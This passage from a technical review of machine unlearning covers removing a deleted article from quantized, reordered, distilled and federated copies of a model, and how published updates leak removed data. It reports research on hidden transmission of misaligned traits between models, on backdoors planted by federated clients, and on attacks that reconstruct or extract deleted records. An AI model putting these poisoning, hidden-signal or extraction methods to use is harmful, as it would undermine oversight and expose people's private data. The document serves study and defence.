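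SURE, the remedy in the last column, makes larger changes to fewer weights. It raises the learning rate well above the usual level for unlearning and trains only the modules with the largest gradients on the forget set. The forgetting then survives rounding, but with gradient ascent and retained text, the full-precision model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2. Zhang and colleagues also found the method very sensitive to its settings. *QUAIL* (2026) explains the failure the same way and proposes unlearning methods that account for quantization.

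A holder who has only a quantized copy is worse off than these experiments suggest. The copy's weights already sit exactly on the steps, so if the holder adds Δ and rounds again, every change smaller than half a step disappears. The 0.26 weight from the example is stored as 0.3. Subtracting 0.03 gives 0.27, which rounds back to 0.3.

It is better to add Δ to the full-precision model, quantize the result and test the forgetting again. For the thirteen quantized copies of Granite 3.1, the provider could do this once on behalf of all holders. If the full-precision version no longer exists, the holder can run Δ as a separate, higher-precision adapter alongside the quantized weights. Larger updates like SURE's would survive rounding better, but they are also more likely to interfere with a descendant's fine-tuning.

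### Reordering the update for another model

Two models can have the same architecture and similar abilities but store them in different places. Suppose one neuron in a layer responds to names and another to dates. Swapping the two neurons, along with their connections to the next layer, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. If P is the matrix that reorders a layer's neurons, the new weights are

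W₁′ = PW₁ and W₂′ = W₂Pᵀ

An update for the original order would now change the date neuron where it should change the name neuron. Re-basin methods look for the reordering that best aligns two models. TransFusion, the method by Rinaldi and colleagues, does this for transformers without any data:

1. Match the attention heads of the two models. It compares their singular values, which don't depend on the order of the rows and columns.
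2. Within each matched pair, reorder the rows to make the weights as similar as possible.
3. Make the reordering consistent wherever the network adds a layer's input to its output.
4. Reorder the weight change in the same way and add it to the new model.

The matching depends only on the two base models, so a provider could do it once and reuse it for every later update. However, the method transfers little of a skill. Rinaldi and colleagues moved fine-tuning vectors between two CLIP models that had trained on different data:

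| Task | New model alone (%) | Direct addition (points) | After reordering (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 49.02 | −7.62 | +4.95 |
| Textures | 47.50 | −0.15 | +0.21 |
| Traffic signs | 43.42 | −5.39 | +1.10 |
| House numbers | 45.97 | −22.00 | +3.64 |

The fine-tuned source models scored well above 95% on every task except textures, so even the best gain was about a tenth of what was possible. Reordering mainly prevented the damage that direct addition caused. Using ten labelled images per class to set the strength of the change in each layer raised the gain on house numbers to 10.52 points, but for unlearning, those examples would have to come from the forget set.

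Nobody appears to have reordered an unlearning update. With transfer this weak, most of the unwanted material would probably stay in the new model.

### Correcting the outputs with δ-unlearning

A provider can also leave a model's weights alone and correct its outputs. Before a language model chooses a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. In *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) add a correction from two smaller models to these scores:

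logits = ℓ(large) + α[ℓ(small, unlearned) − ℓ(small, original)]

The two small models start out identical, so the correction is zero at first. Training then changes one of them, applying an unlearning loss to the combined output while the large model stays frozen. The formula multiplies the large model's probability for each token by

[p(small, unlearned) / p(small, original)]^α

and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

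One TOFU question is about the genre of an invented author who writes about geology. Suppose the large model gives "geology" 80% and "mythology" 20%, the original small model gives them 60% and 40%, and the unlearned small model gives them 10% and 90%. At α = 1, each of the large model's probabilities is multiplied by the unlearned small model's probability divided by the original's. This gives about 0.13 and 0.45, so after rescaling to sum to 1, the probability of "geology" falls to 23%. In the actual test, the combined model still answered "geology" at α = 0.5, switched to "mythology" at α = 1 and produced gibberish at α = 5.

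Because the formula adds scores token by token, all three models need the same vocabulary. Their shapes and sizes can differ, so the method could work for pruned models, quantized copies and distilled models that kept their teacher's vocabulary.

Huang and colleagues tested offset unlearning on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using 7-billion-parameter models to supply the correction. They tuned each method until the model's answers about the forgotten authors overlapped with the true answers about as much as the retrained reference model's did. Relabelling trains the model to decline to answer.

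| Unlearning method | Utility, direct training | Utility, δ-unlearning | Forget quality, direct training | Forget quality, δ-unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.327 | 0.486 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gradient difference | 0.514 | 0.505 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 0.335 | 0.504 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Relabelling | 0.561 | 0.586 | 6.6 × 10⁻¹² | 3.0 × 10⁻¹³ |

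The reference's utility was 0.629. δ-unlearning preserved more utility than direct training in three of the four comparisons, but every forget quality was far below the 0.05 threshold, so all of these models failed to forget.

The holder also has to run all three models for every token, which here means 27 billion weights instead of 13 billion. Smaller correction models require less computation. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model corrected by two half-billion-parameter models, utility was 0.488, compared with 0.378 for direct training, but forget quality fell to 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁰.

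Huang and colleagues trained each correction together with its intended large model, so it is unclear whether a provider could train one correction and send it to many descendants. Zhang and colleagues object that the method doesn't meet the definition of unlearning, because the weights don't match those of a retrained model. This objection is as serious for a deletion request as it is with a detachable adapter, because the article stays in the large model.

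### Training a new student from a corrected teacher

A more thorough remedy for a distilled student is to correct its teacher and distil again. An experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* shows that the new student should not start from the old one's weights. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, with Korean as the ability to remove, and an ideal reference model on English alone.

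They then trained the bilingual model and a new model with random weights to imitate the reference's outputs. Both matched the reference almost perfectly. But when the researchers trained all the models on Korean, the bilingual model regained it quickly, while the new model learned it about as slowly as the reference did. The same happened with arithmetic, where the abilities to remove were multiplication and division.

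An already trained student that learns from a corrected teacher's answers could therefore come to behave like the teacher while keeping its earlier knowledge. Starting with a randomly initialized student avoids this problem, even if the teacher is imperfect. When Lee and colleagues distilled ordinary unlearned models into randomly initialized networks, the students resisted relearning much better than their teachers.

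Distillation still needs a good teacher. In the arithmetic test, it helped less with an RMU teacher, which had kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for the best teacher. *DUET* (2026) reports that a teacher badly damaged by gradient ascent produced a student that forgot poorly and had weak general knowledge.

Training from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also propose a cheaper version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It damages a copy of the unlearned model and then repairs the copy by distillation. The student starts from

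θ(start) = (1 − α)θ(unlearned) + αβN

where N is a set of random weights, α controls the damage and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 whose random counterpart is 0.2 becomes 0.212. The student then trains on the unlearned model's outputs until it recovers at least 95% of that model's performance on retained material, or reaches a limit on training. Greater damage makes the forgetting more durable but the repair longer.

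At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the computing power that retraining took and needing labels for only 0.01% of the training data. On WMDP, it slowed relearning in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods struck a similar balance between resisting relearning and preserving MMLU performance. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, since it used text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data.

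A company that already plans to distil a new small model can apply unlearning to the teacher first at little extra cost. For students already in use, someone has to pay for a new round of distillation. These experiments removed broad abilities, so they don't show whether distillation would keep a single person's article out of a new student.

### Limiting the retraining with PURGE

A developer who expects deletion requests can organise the training so that each request affects only a few student models. *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning for Distillation* (Quan, Li and Montana, 2025) proposes a method for this called PURGE. It builds on SISA, an older scheme that divides the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model that saw it, starting from a checkpoint saved before the model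 saw the example.

This scheme does not work with ordinary distillation because every student learns from all the teachers. PURGE gives each student its own group of teachers. With 32 teachers and 8 students, each student has four teachers and four chunks of training data. The first teacher labels the first chunk, the first two label the second chunk together, and so on.

Suppose someone's data must be deleted from the third teacher in one group. The developer then takes these steps:

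1. Retrain that teacher without the data.
2. Relabel the third and fourth chunks for its student.
3. Return the student to the checkpoint saved after the second chunk, and train it again from there.

The other seven students never learned from that teacher, so they need no change. If N is the number of students, c the number of teachers per student and r the number of slices in each chunk, with a checkpoint after each slice, the student side retrains faster than under plain SISA by a factor of

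N × (6c²r + 6c) / (4c²r + 3cr + 3c − r + 3)

For this example with r = 1, the factor is 10.7. With 32 students and one teacher each, the factor is 32. Quan and colleagues measured about that speed-up across 100 deletion requests on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The students scored 97.16%, compared with 97.08% under plain SISA.

PURGE removes the deleted data's influence exactly, because it retrains the affected models without that data. However, dividing the data can make all the models weaker. On CIFAR-100, the 32 teachers together reached only 30.5% accuracy and the students 26–27%, probably in part because each teacher saw fewer than 2,000 images. Quan and colleagues didn't test large language models, for which training many separate teachers would take a lot of compute. PURGE also doesn't work for students that already exist, or for federated systems in which models repeatedly teach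 each other.

### Why filtering a teacher's outputs may not be enough

A student can pick up a trait from its teacher's outputs even when they never mention it. Keeping the old teacher and deleting every mention of the article from its outputs before a student trains on them can therefore fail, although it would be much less work than replacing the teacher. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out everything except numbers and punctuation, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

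More harmful traits also passed through the numbers. When the teacher was a version of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, its student gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for control students. These traits passed reliably only between models with the same base. Preferences also passed in both directions between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share their initial weights.

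Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. The main idea is visible in the tangent-space approximation from earlier. Let v be the teacher's weights minus the student's. If v is small and the student imitates the teacher's output on some input x, a training step with squared error moves the student's weights in the direction J(x)ᵀJ(x)v. The component of this move towards the teacher is proportional to

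vᵀJ(x)ᵀJ(x)v = ‖J(x)v‖²

which is never negative. Imitation therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's weights, and usually moves it closer, whatever x is about.

This creates a risk for corrected models too. Suppose someone trains the July model, θ0 + Δ, on letters written by the clinic's uncorrected model, θ0 + τ. Here v = τ − Δ, so imitating the letters could partly undo Δ even if none mentions the article. Nobody appears to have tested this, and the approximation may not hold for a heavily fine-tuned teacher.

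A preference for owls is much simpler than a memorised article, but filtered data can also transmit more complex things. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a task that no model could have trained on before. They then trained a student from the same base on the teacher's word lists and answers to general questions, none of which contained digits. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's. This worked only when the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for each token. Ordinary text was enough to improve a skill the student already had, raising its accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%.

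*Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) studies the case closest to a deletion request. Student models trained on a teacher's output probabilities learned some of the data the teacher had memorised, even though their training set excluded that data. Most of the evidence comes from small networks, and the one language model test used synthetic data.

Researchers disagree about how general hidden transmission is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it depended on the rank of the student's adapter, disappeared with full fine-tuning and usually weakened when the test used a different system prompt from training. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found it with full fine-tuning in a 160-million-parameter model.

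Tang and colleagues also found that preferences can transfer without a shared base, but much less often and much more weakly. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students acquired a stronger preference than any control student, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points among them. When the models had different initial weights and saw their training data in a different order, only 19% of students did, and the median increase was 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

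Filtering can still keep a student from copying the article directly, but it doesn't replace correcting the teacher before it generates the training data. Cloud and colleagues also warn that distillation may fail to unlearn if the teacher and student have similar bases. This could be a weakness of UNDO at low α, where the student keeps most of the unlearned model's weights. A student with new random weights or an unrelated base is safer, provided that base didn't learn the article from its own training data.

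## What does federated unlearning show about deleting data from many copies?

Federated learning trains a shared model on data that never leaves the people or organisations that collected it. In each of many rounds, a server sends the current model to the participants (clients), each client trains it on their own data, and the server adds the average of their weight changes to the model. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, and a model that predicts how much oxygen COVID-19 patients will need.

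If a client asks the server to remove its data, the server has much the same problem as the provider of a public model, because many copies already contain what the model learned from that data. But the server knows who has the copies and can contact their holders, so federated unlearning shows what is possible under better conditions than a provider has. None of the experiments below adds a provider's unlearning update to an existing public descendant, which makes them evidence about transfer only by analogy.

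### Why a client's updates can't simply be subtracted

Suppose a model has one weight and two clients. The model fits client A's data best when the weight is 2, and client B's when it is 6. In each round, each client's training moves the weight halfway to that client's best value, and the server averages the two changes.

| Round | Weight before | A's update | B's update | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
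| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

If B now withdraws, the server could subtract B's share of the changes, which is half of 6.5. That leaves a weight of 0.25, but three rounds of training on A's data alone would have given 1.75. A's updates in rounds 2 and 3 were small or negative because B had already pushed the weight up, so they differ from the updates A would have made without B.

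*Federated Unlearning with Knowledge Distillation* (Wu, Zhu and Mitra, 2022) describes a basic difficulty of the field, which is that each update depends on all earlier ones and the error grows with every further round. The clinic's fine-tuning vector has the same weakness, because the clinic computed it from a base that contained the article.

### Two early methods

FedEraser, from Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Unlearning*, recalculates the later updates. During training, the server stores every client's update at regular intervals. After a deletion request, it starts again from the initial model and rebuilds it without the departing client. At each stored round, the remaining clients train the rebuilt model briefly, and the server combines the length of the old update with the direction of the new one:

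calibrated update = ‖old update‖ × (new update) / ‖new update‖

An old update of (3, 4) has length 5. If brief training now gives (0, 0.5), the calibrated update keeps the old length but takes the new direction, which gives (0, 5). Storing every second round and halving the clients' training makes this about four times as fast as retraining.

On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, FedEraser took 751 seconds and reached 56.2% accuracy, while retraining took 3,010 seconds and was about half a percentage point more accurate. Adding up the stored updates without calibrating them took a fraction of a second but reached only 40.8% accuracy. Nobody appears to have tried it, but the clinic could calibrate Δ in a similar way by keeping its length and recomputing its direction for the clinic's own weights, perhaps from the estimated forget gradient, g + Hτ.

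FedEraser needs the remaining clients to take part and to have kept their data. Wu and colleagues' method needs neither. It subtracts the departing client's stored updates despite the error this causes, then repairs the model by distillation. The original model is the teacher, and the server supplies unlabelled images. These are the accuracies on ordinary test images:

| Dataset | Original (%) | After subtraction (%) | After distillation (%) | Retrained (%) |
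|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.0 | 52.2 | 97.7 | 98.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.8 | 10.0 | 78.8 | 79.5 |
| Traffic signs | 93.0 | 3.9 | 92.1 | 92.7 |

The experiments measured forgetting with a backdoor planted by the departing client, a pattern of pixels that made the model misclassify an image, for example a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The backdoor worked at least 99% of the time in the original models and never after subtraction. After distillation it still never worked, except on CIFAR-10, where it succeeded 6.4% of the time. The retrained model, which had no backdoor, made the same error 7.0% of the time.

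The result after subtraction is weak evidence of forgetting, because 10% accuracy on ten classes is chance level. The repaired models are better evidence, but their teacher still had the backdoor. Wu and colleagues argue that the backdoor didn't pass to the student because no distillation image contained the trigger pattern. Knowledge without such a clear trigger might pass more easily. Cloud and colleagues later showed that traits can pass through unrelated outputs when teacher and student share a base, as they do here.

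Subtracting a client's stored updates is the closest federated method to weight arithmetic across copies, since it applies a stored weight change to a model that has been trained further. The poor accuracy after subtraction is a reason for caution, but the change was also much larger than a typical unlearning update. It included all the updates from one of ten clients, or one of five for the traffic signs. The server could also separate that client's contribution because it had arrived separately, whereas nobody stored a separate update for one Wikipedia article when the base model was trained.

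### Personalised models and adapters

Ng and colleagues say federated unlearning is still at an early stage. They list several unsolved problems, including clients who have left and are hard to reach, and malicious clients who request deletions to damage the model.

*pFedUL* (Liu, Li and Zhang, 2026) points out that most methods also assume that everyone uses the same model. In personalised federated learning, each client has some layers of its own, or a complete model that a penalty keeps close to the shared one. These personal models are the nearest federated equivalent of fine-tuned descendants.

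pFedUL estimates how strongly the departing client influenced each shared layer, using Fisher information that the server collected during training. It then changes only the most affected layers. In the versions with a few personal layers, each remaining client retrains those layers on its own data while the shared ones stay fixed.

In one CIFAR-10 test with 20 clients, the remaining clients' accuracy was 84.2%, compared with 84.9% after full retraining and 79.5% when FedEraser corrected the shared layers. An attack correctly guessed whether the model had trained on a given image 79.1% of the time before unlearning and 51.1% of the time afterward, which is close to chance.

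Clients kept 94.8% of their earlier accuracy after one pass through their own data and 97.5% after two, and more training added almost nothing. After the clinic adds Δ, a short round of training on its letters might repair its model in the same way. But the clinic fine-tuned all of the model's weights, so the model has no separate personal layers, and training the whole model could bring back the article.

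The version in which clients have complete models is closer to the clinic's case. In that version, pFedUL corrects the shared model, and each client trains its own model a little further with a penalty for differing from the corrected shared model. The client's model could still keep much of what it learned from the old shared model. Liu and colleagues report an attack accuracy of 51.5% for this version but don't give separate figures for the shared and personal models.

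For language models, recent work merges adapters. Shah, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *FIRM*, have some clients train adapters to forget dangerous knowledge, while another trains one to preserve general knowledge. They compare their merging method with FULM, from *Hierarchical Federated Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), which adds together the updates for different subjects. FIRM instead takes a weighted average for each weight, giving more influence to clients whose data depends on it more:

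combined change = Σ FᵢΔᵢ / Σ Fᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the change from client i's adapter and Fᵢ is its Fisher value. FIRM computes one such average for the forgetting updates and another for the preserving ones, then adds the two. The table shows the effect of making Zephyr forget more subjects. Zephyr's MMLU score was 54.5% before unlearning.

| Subjects to forget | Size of FULM's update | MMLU with FULM (%) | Size of FIRM's update | MMLU with FIRM (%) |
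|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.73 | 54.2 | 1.65 | 52.7 |
| Biology, cybersecurity | 1.44 | 43.3 | 2.59 | 47.4 |
| Biology, cybersecurity, chemistry | 1.86 | 24.0 | 2.78 | 39.1 |

Unlearning three subjects with FULM reduced general knowledge to the level of guessing. A provider who publishes a new Δ every month could cause similar damage if holders add every one. FIRM slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In its main test, it lowered the biology score from 63.1% to 42.4% and MMLU to 48.3%. K-FADE, which had all the data in one place, removed more of the biology from the same model with much less damage to MMLU.

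### HERD: when corrected models learn from uncorrected ones

Some federations contain models of different sizes. A server can't average their weights, but the models can train on each other's outputs, which is called mutual distillation. The server's large model, the teacher, answers a set of public prompts, and the clients' smaller models, the students, train on the answers. The students then answer the same prompts, and the teacher trains on their answers. The server also averages students that have the same architecture and stores old teacher answers for reuse.

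In such a system, the teacher can relearn the deleted material from its students, so correcting only the teacher is not enough. *Tracing Knowledge Lineage for Federated Unlearning under Mutual Distillation* (Ding, Huang and Wang, 2026) presents HERD, which identifies which copies (the teacher, a student or the store of answers) need correcting.

Let r be a list with one number for each copy, the fraction of the deleted data's effect that remains there. A value of 1 means that nothing has been removed, and 0 matches a model trained without the data. From one round to the next,

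r[t+1] = W[t] r[t]

The entry of W in row i and column j is the fraction of copy j's residual that copy i receives. Each diagonal entry is the fraction of its own residual that a copy keeps after its own training.

Averaging spreads a residual across models without changing the total, W, while distillation copies the residual and increases W. If the server averages two models with residuals of 1 and 0, both end up at 0.5 and W is still 1. If a teacher with a residual of 1 trains two students that each absorb half of it, the teacher keeps its own residual and W rises to 2.

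Suppose a teacher keeps 0.7 of its residual each round and absorbs 0.1 of its student's. The student keeps 0.6 and absorbs 0.2 of the teacher's. If the residuals are 1 and 0.5 and the server corrects only the teacher, they change as follows:

| Rounds after correction | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.065 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.0645 | 0.127 |

The teacher relearns some of the material before it fades from both models. Added up over all copies and all later rounds, the residuals give the total exposure, which is 2 in this case. HERD calculates it without simulating each round, by giving every copy a copy weight:

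φ = (I − W̄ᵀ)⁻¹ 1

W̄ is the average of W, allowing for clients that are sometimes offline, I is the identity matrix, and 1 is a column of ones. A copy's weight is the total future exposure that one unit of residual in that copy would cause, including what returns to the teacher. In the example, the weight is 6 for the teacher and 4 for the student, so a residual of 0.5 in the student causes an exposure of 2.

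The server sets a limit, δ, and chooses the cheapest set of copies to correct so that the others satisfy

Σ φⱼrⱼ ≤ δ

If all corrections require the same resources, HERD corrects models in descending order of φⱼrⱼ until the remaining exposure is within the limit. In the example, the exposure without correction is 6 + 2 = 8. Correcting the teacher reduces it to 2, which is enough for a limit of 3, but a limit of 1 requires correcting the student too. When the resources differ, HERD treats the choice as a knapsack problem, a standard problem of selecting items under a limit.

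This works only if the residual shrinks over time. The copy number, the largest eigenvalue of W̄, is the factor by which the residual eventually grows or shrinks each round. It is 0.8 in the example, but would reach 1 with six such students. At 1 or above, any remaining residual causes total exposure to grow without limit, so every copy needs correcting unless the server can stop the copying. Ding and colleagues prove that averaging alone keeps the copy number below 1 if each copy loses some of its residual during its own training.

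Measuring r directly would require sending the deleted data to every client, so HERD estimates it from the server's records of which clients received which outputs. To learn how much each type of transfer passes on, the server adds harmless invented facts at the start of training and tracks their spread. HERD also accounts for hidden transmission between models with the same base.

After a deletion request, the server makes the teacher unlearn the data and removes affected answers from the store. The selected students then train on the corrected teacher's answers. The server also screens all later exchanges and discards outputs that contain the deleted material.

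The server can't correct offline clients immediately, so it looks up each client's last exchange and estimates that client's residual. When a client returns, the server recalculates the client's copy weight. If φⱼrⱼ exceeds what remains of the limit, the server corrects the client before accepting anything from it. Otherwise, the server lets the client rejoin with screening.

### HERD in a simulation with 50 clients

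Ding and colleagues gave each of 50 clients data on four of the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Half of the students were smaller Qwen models and half were Llama models. About a fifth of the clients were offline at any time. After ten rounds, one client asked for its data to be deleted, and training continued for ten more rounds.

The table gives averages over five runs. Exposure is measured in holder-rounds, where a holder is a copy, so one copy with its full residual for one round counts as 1. The last column shows how far the teacher's answers moved back towards the forgotten ones.

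| Method | Copies corrected | Exposure | Cost (seconds) | Teacher's relearning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | Teacher only | 171.9 | 20 | 4.7 |
| PURGE | Those trained on affected parts of the data | 43.8 | 449 | 0.5 |
| FIUn | All that inherited the data | 26.6 | 228 | 1.0 |
| DU | All that inherited the data | 17.9 | 230 | 0.3 |
| UNDO | All that inherited the data | 16.4 | 1,372 | 0.0 |
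| HERD | Selected copies | 13.5 | 83 | 0.5 |
| Retraining | All | 0 | 4,035 | 0.1 |

Correcting only the teacher used few resources but left more than ten times as much exposure as HERD did. HERD corrected about 16 copies on average, while FIUn, DU and UNDO corrected about 35. FIUn, which shrinks weights according to their Fisher values, also lowered the teacher's utility to 12.9%, compared with 14.8% after retraining and 14.7% with HERD.

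HERD left less exposure than UNDO, but the difference is small relative to the variation between runs (standard deviations of 1.8 and 3.3), and UNDO was more effective at preventing the teacher from relearning. HERD's saving in resources is much clearer, although UNDO uses a lot of them because it damages and rebuilds each student. Compared with DU, which sends every affected copy a calculated correction, HERD left 25% less exposure and used about a third of the resources.

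The experiment is easier in one important way than deleting data from a base model, because the data about the invented authors entered through a single client and most of the other copies learned about them only indirectly. Every descendant of the January base directly inherited what the base had learned from the article, and many may still retain nearly all of it.

### When deleted data shapes the data that remains

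Retraining without the deleted data is normally the ideal, but it can fail if that data influenced what was collected later. *When Unlearning Fails* (Ding, Huang and Dong, 2026) studies robot-control models that keep training on their own successful attempts at tasks. Suppose one client's demonstrations taught the shared model a certain way to open a drawer. Other clients using that model may later record the same behaviour. Deleting the demonstrations leaves those recordings in the retain set, and training on them can bring the behaviour back. Ding, Huang and Dong call this an influence echo.

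The researchers simulated five clients with ten tasks from LIBERO, a robotics benchmark. They deleted either a set of recordings, a client's data or a whole task, then continued training for eight rounds. The table shows how much of the deleted behaviour returned in a 1-billion-parameter model, averaged over those rounds. A value of 1 means the behaviour returned completely.

| Method | Set of recordings | One client | One task |
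|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the retained data | 0.93 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Best of five earlier unlearning methods | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| MUTE | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Model never exposed to the data or its echoes | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

The last row is the fairest target. Its values aren't always zero, because a model can learn similar behaviour from other data. Retraining's results were far from this target, while MUTE, the paper's own method, removed more than necessary in the first column.

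MUTE makes the model unlearn the data and also excludes later recordings that the data may have influenced. The server estimates this influence from a record of which model version each client used and when. The estimates were almost useless for picking out affected recordings, which they ranked correctly 51% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. MUTE worked because its threshold excluded nearly everything recorded after the deleted data entered training. Excluding this much hurt performance. After one client's data was deleted, the model succeeded at 40.5% of its remaining tasks, compared with 56.2% after retraining.

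This affects the advice to redo fine-tuning on the corrected base. If the clinic drafted letters with its old model and used the edited drafts as training data, those letters depend partly on the old base, though they are unlikely to contain anything about the article. But if a holder generated biographies with the old base, training on them could put the same private details back into the corrected base.

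### What a provider of open weights lacks

HERD and MUTE depend on a server that records every transfer, but no such record exists for downloaded weights. Most models on Hugging Face have no recorded parent, and copies on private computers don't appear there. A provider also can't see who trained a model on a descendant's outputs.

Stored updates are also missing. *FedQUIT* (2024) doesn't need them because the departing client unlearns its own data from the current model in a single round. *Priority-Aware Learning-Unlearning Correction for Dynamic Decentralized LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers devices that have only their current adapters and a frozen base, much like the hobbyist. In both cases, though, the participants still belong to a system through which their cooperation can be requested.

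A provider has no way to contact every holder, and HERD's option of correcting only some copies is less useful here because it relies on the residual fading as the models keep training. The clinic's model doesn't change between March and September, so if nobody corrects it, its residual stays the same and its exposure grows for as long as people use it. Merging public models also usually increases the number of copies, because it creates a third model and leaves both parents in place, whereas in HERD the average replaces the original models.

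The provider could still use the idea behind copy weights to decide which descendants to address first. A descendant that many people merge, fine-tune or use to generate training data deserves attention before one that nobody builds on, even if the second is closer to the base model.

Finally, a federated server can refuse an uncorrected copy. Similarly, a company that hosts its customers' fine-tuned models can refuse to run them until it has corrected them. But the clinic's downloaded model never has to reconnect to anything, so the provider can't block it. The provider can only keep the outputs of old descendants out of its own future training data, as far as it can recognise them.

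## Does publishing the update reveal what was removed?

The provider computes Δ from the forget set, so Δ carries information about that set. Releasing only the July file wouldn't hide Δ, because the provider can't recall copies of the January file. Anyone who kept one can recover Δ by subtracting one file from the other.

Anyone with the January file could already query it about the person in the article. Comparing it with the unlearned version may also reveal whose data the provider removed and make that data easier to recover. The experiments below compare an original model with its unlearned version. Anyone with the January file and Δ has both, so this evidence applies more directly to published updates than most of the evidence on transfer does.

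### Why the difference carries the data

If the provider takes a single step of gradient ascent with step size η, then

Δ = ηg

where g is the gradient of the forget loss at the base weights. In a linear model with squared error, the gradient for one record is a multiple of the record itself. A record of (3, 2) with a prediction error of 0.5 gives (1.5, 1), which has the same proportions.

Retraining doesn't remove the connection. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, show that if someone retrains a linear regression without the record x, the old and new weights satisfy

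C(β(old) − β(new)) = αx

where α is a single number and C is the curvature of the training loss. The curvature distorts the record, but someone with similar public data can estimate C and allow for the distortion. An approximate version holds for other models. K-FADE's step is proportional to G⁻¹g, so its curvature matrix may not hide g from someone who can estimate G on ordinary text.

### Who was in the data

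Membership inference tries to determine whether a record the attacker already has was in a model's training data. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) gave the attacker other data to practice on, but limited access to the two target classifiers, one trained with the record and one retrained without it, to their predicted probabilities. They scored the attack by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

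Comparing the two versions of a decision tree that predicted income gave an AUC of 0.882, while a standard attack on the original alone gave 0.497. For a large image network, the figures were 0.881 and 0.630. But for a small network that read handwritten digits, the comparison reached only 0.511, so the leak depends heavily on the model. In the case of the deletion request, a successful attack would let someone with an old copy of the article confirm that the provider had removed it.

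Deleting some people's data can also expose people who didn't ask for deletion. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, found that after retraining without the forget set, an existing attack recognised 83.4% of the retained images in one dataset as training data, up from 72.3%. That figure doesn't include how often the attack mistook unseen images for training data. Their own attack provides better evidence. It compares the model before and after deletion, and in one test it sorted images into forgotten, retained and unseen with 95.6% accuracy. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) also reports that access to both versions exposes retained data. Chen and colleagues found a weaker effect after deleting a single record, with AUCs below 0.6 for the remaining records.

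### What the data contained

*Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (Hu, Wang et al., 2024) recovered recognisable versions of deleted photos from the weights of two image classifiers. The attacker knew each photo's label but had no other training data. The unlearning method was a single gradient step, the case in which Δ is closest to g. After full retraining, the recovered images were mostly unrecognisable, except when the whole training set was tiny (eight photos in one test).

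An attacker who could only query the two models could still work out which class had lost data. When half the photos in a class had been removed, this worked for all ten classes after the gradient step and for seven after retraining.

Even simple models can leak more than their size suggests. Using the weights from before and after deletion, along with public data of the same kind, Bertran and colleagues reconstructed deleted records almost perfectly from linear regressions on income data. The attack worked even though the provider had fully retrained the models and a standard membership attack on the originals performed close to chance. It also applies to a linear layer trained on top of fixed features, so a provider that corrects only a model's last layer may be particularly exposed.

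Withdrawing every copy of the old version might not hide what was removed either. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) infers which class an image model has forgotten by checking which classes can no longer be reconstructed from it. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) considers an attacker who can query only the unlearned language model and tries to find the questions it was trained to forget.

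### Extracting forgotten text

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence for the clinic's base model in *Breaking the Gold Standard*. They fine-tuned two language models on a collection of texts, then fine-tuned fresh copies on the same collection with a tenth of it, the forget set, left out. The unlearning was therefore exact. The attacker had both versions, or their saved output scores, and knew the beginning of each forgotten text, which was the first half of a sentence or, in TOFU, the question. The table shows how often the attacker recovered the rest exactly.

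| Texts | Model | New version only (%) | Old version only (%) | Both versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
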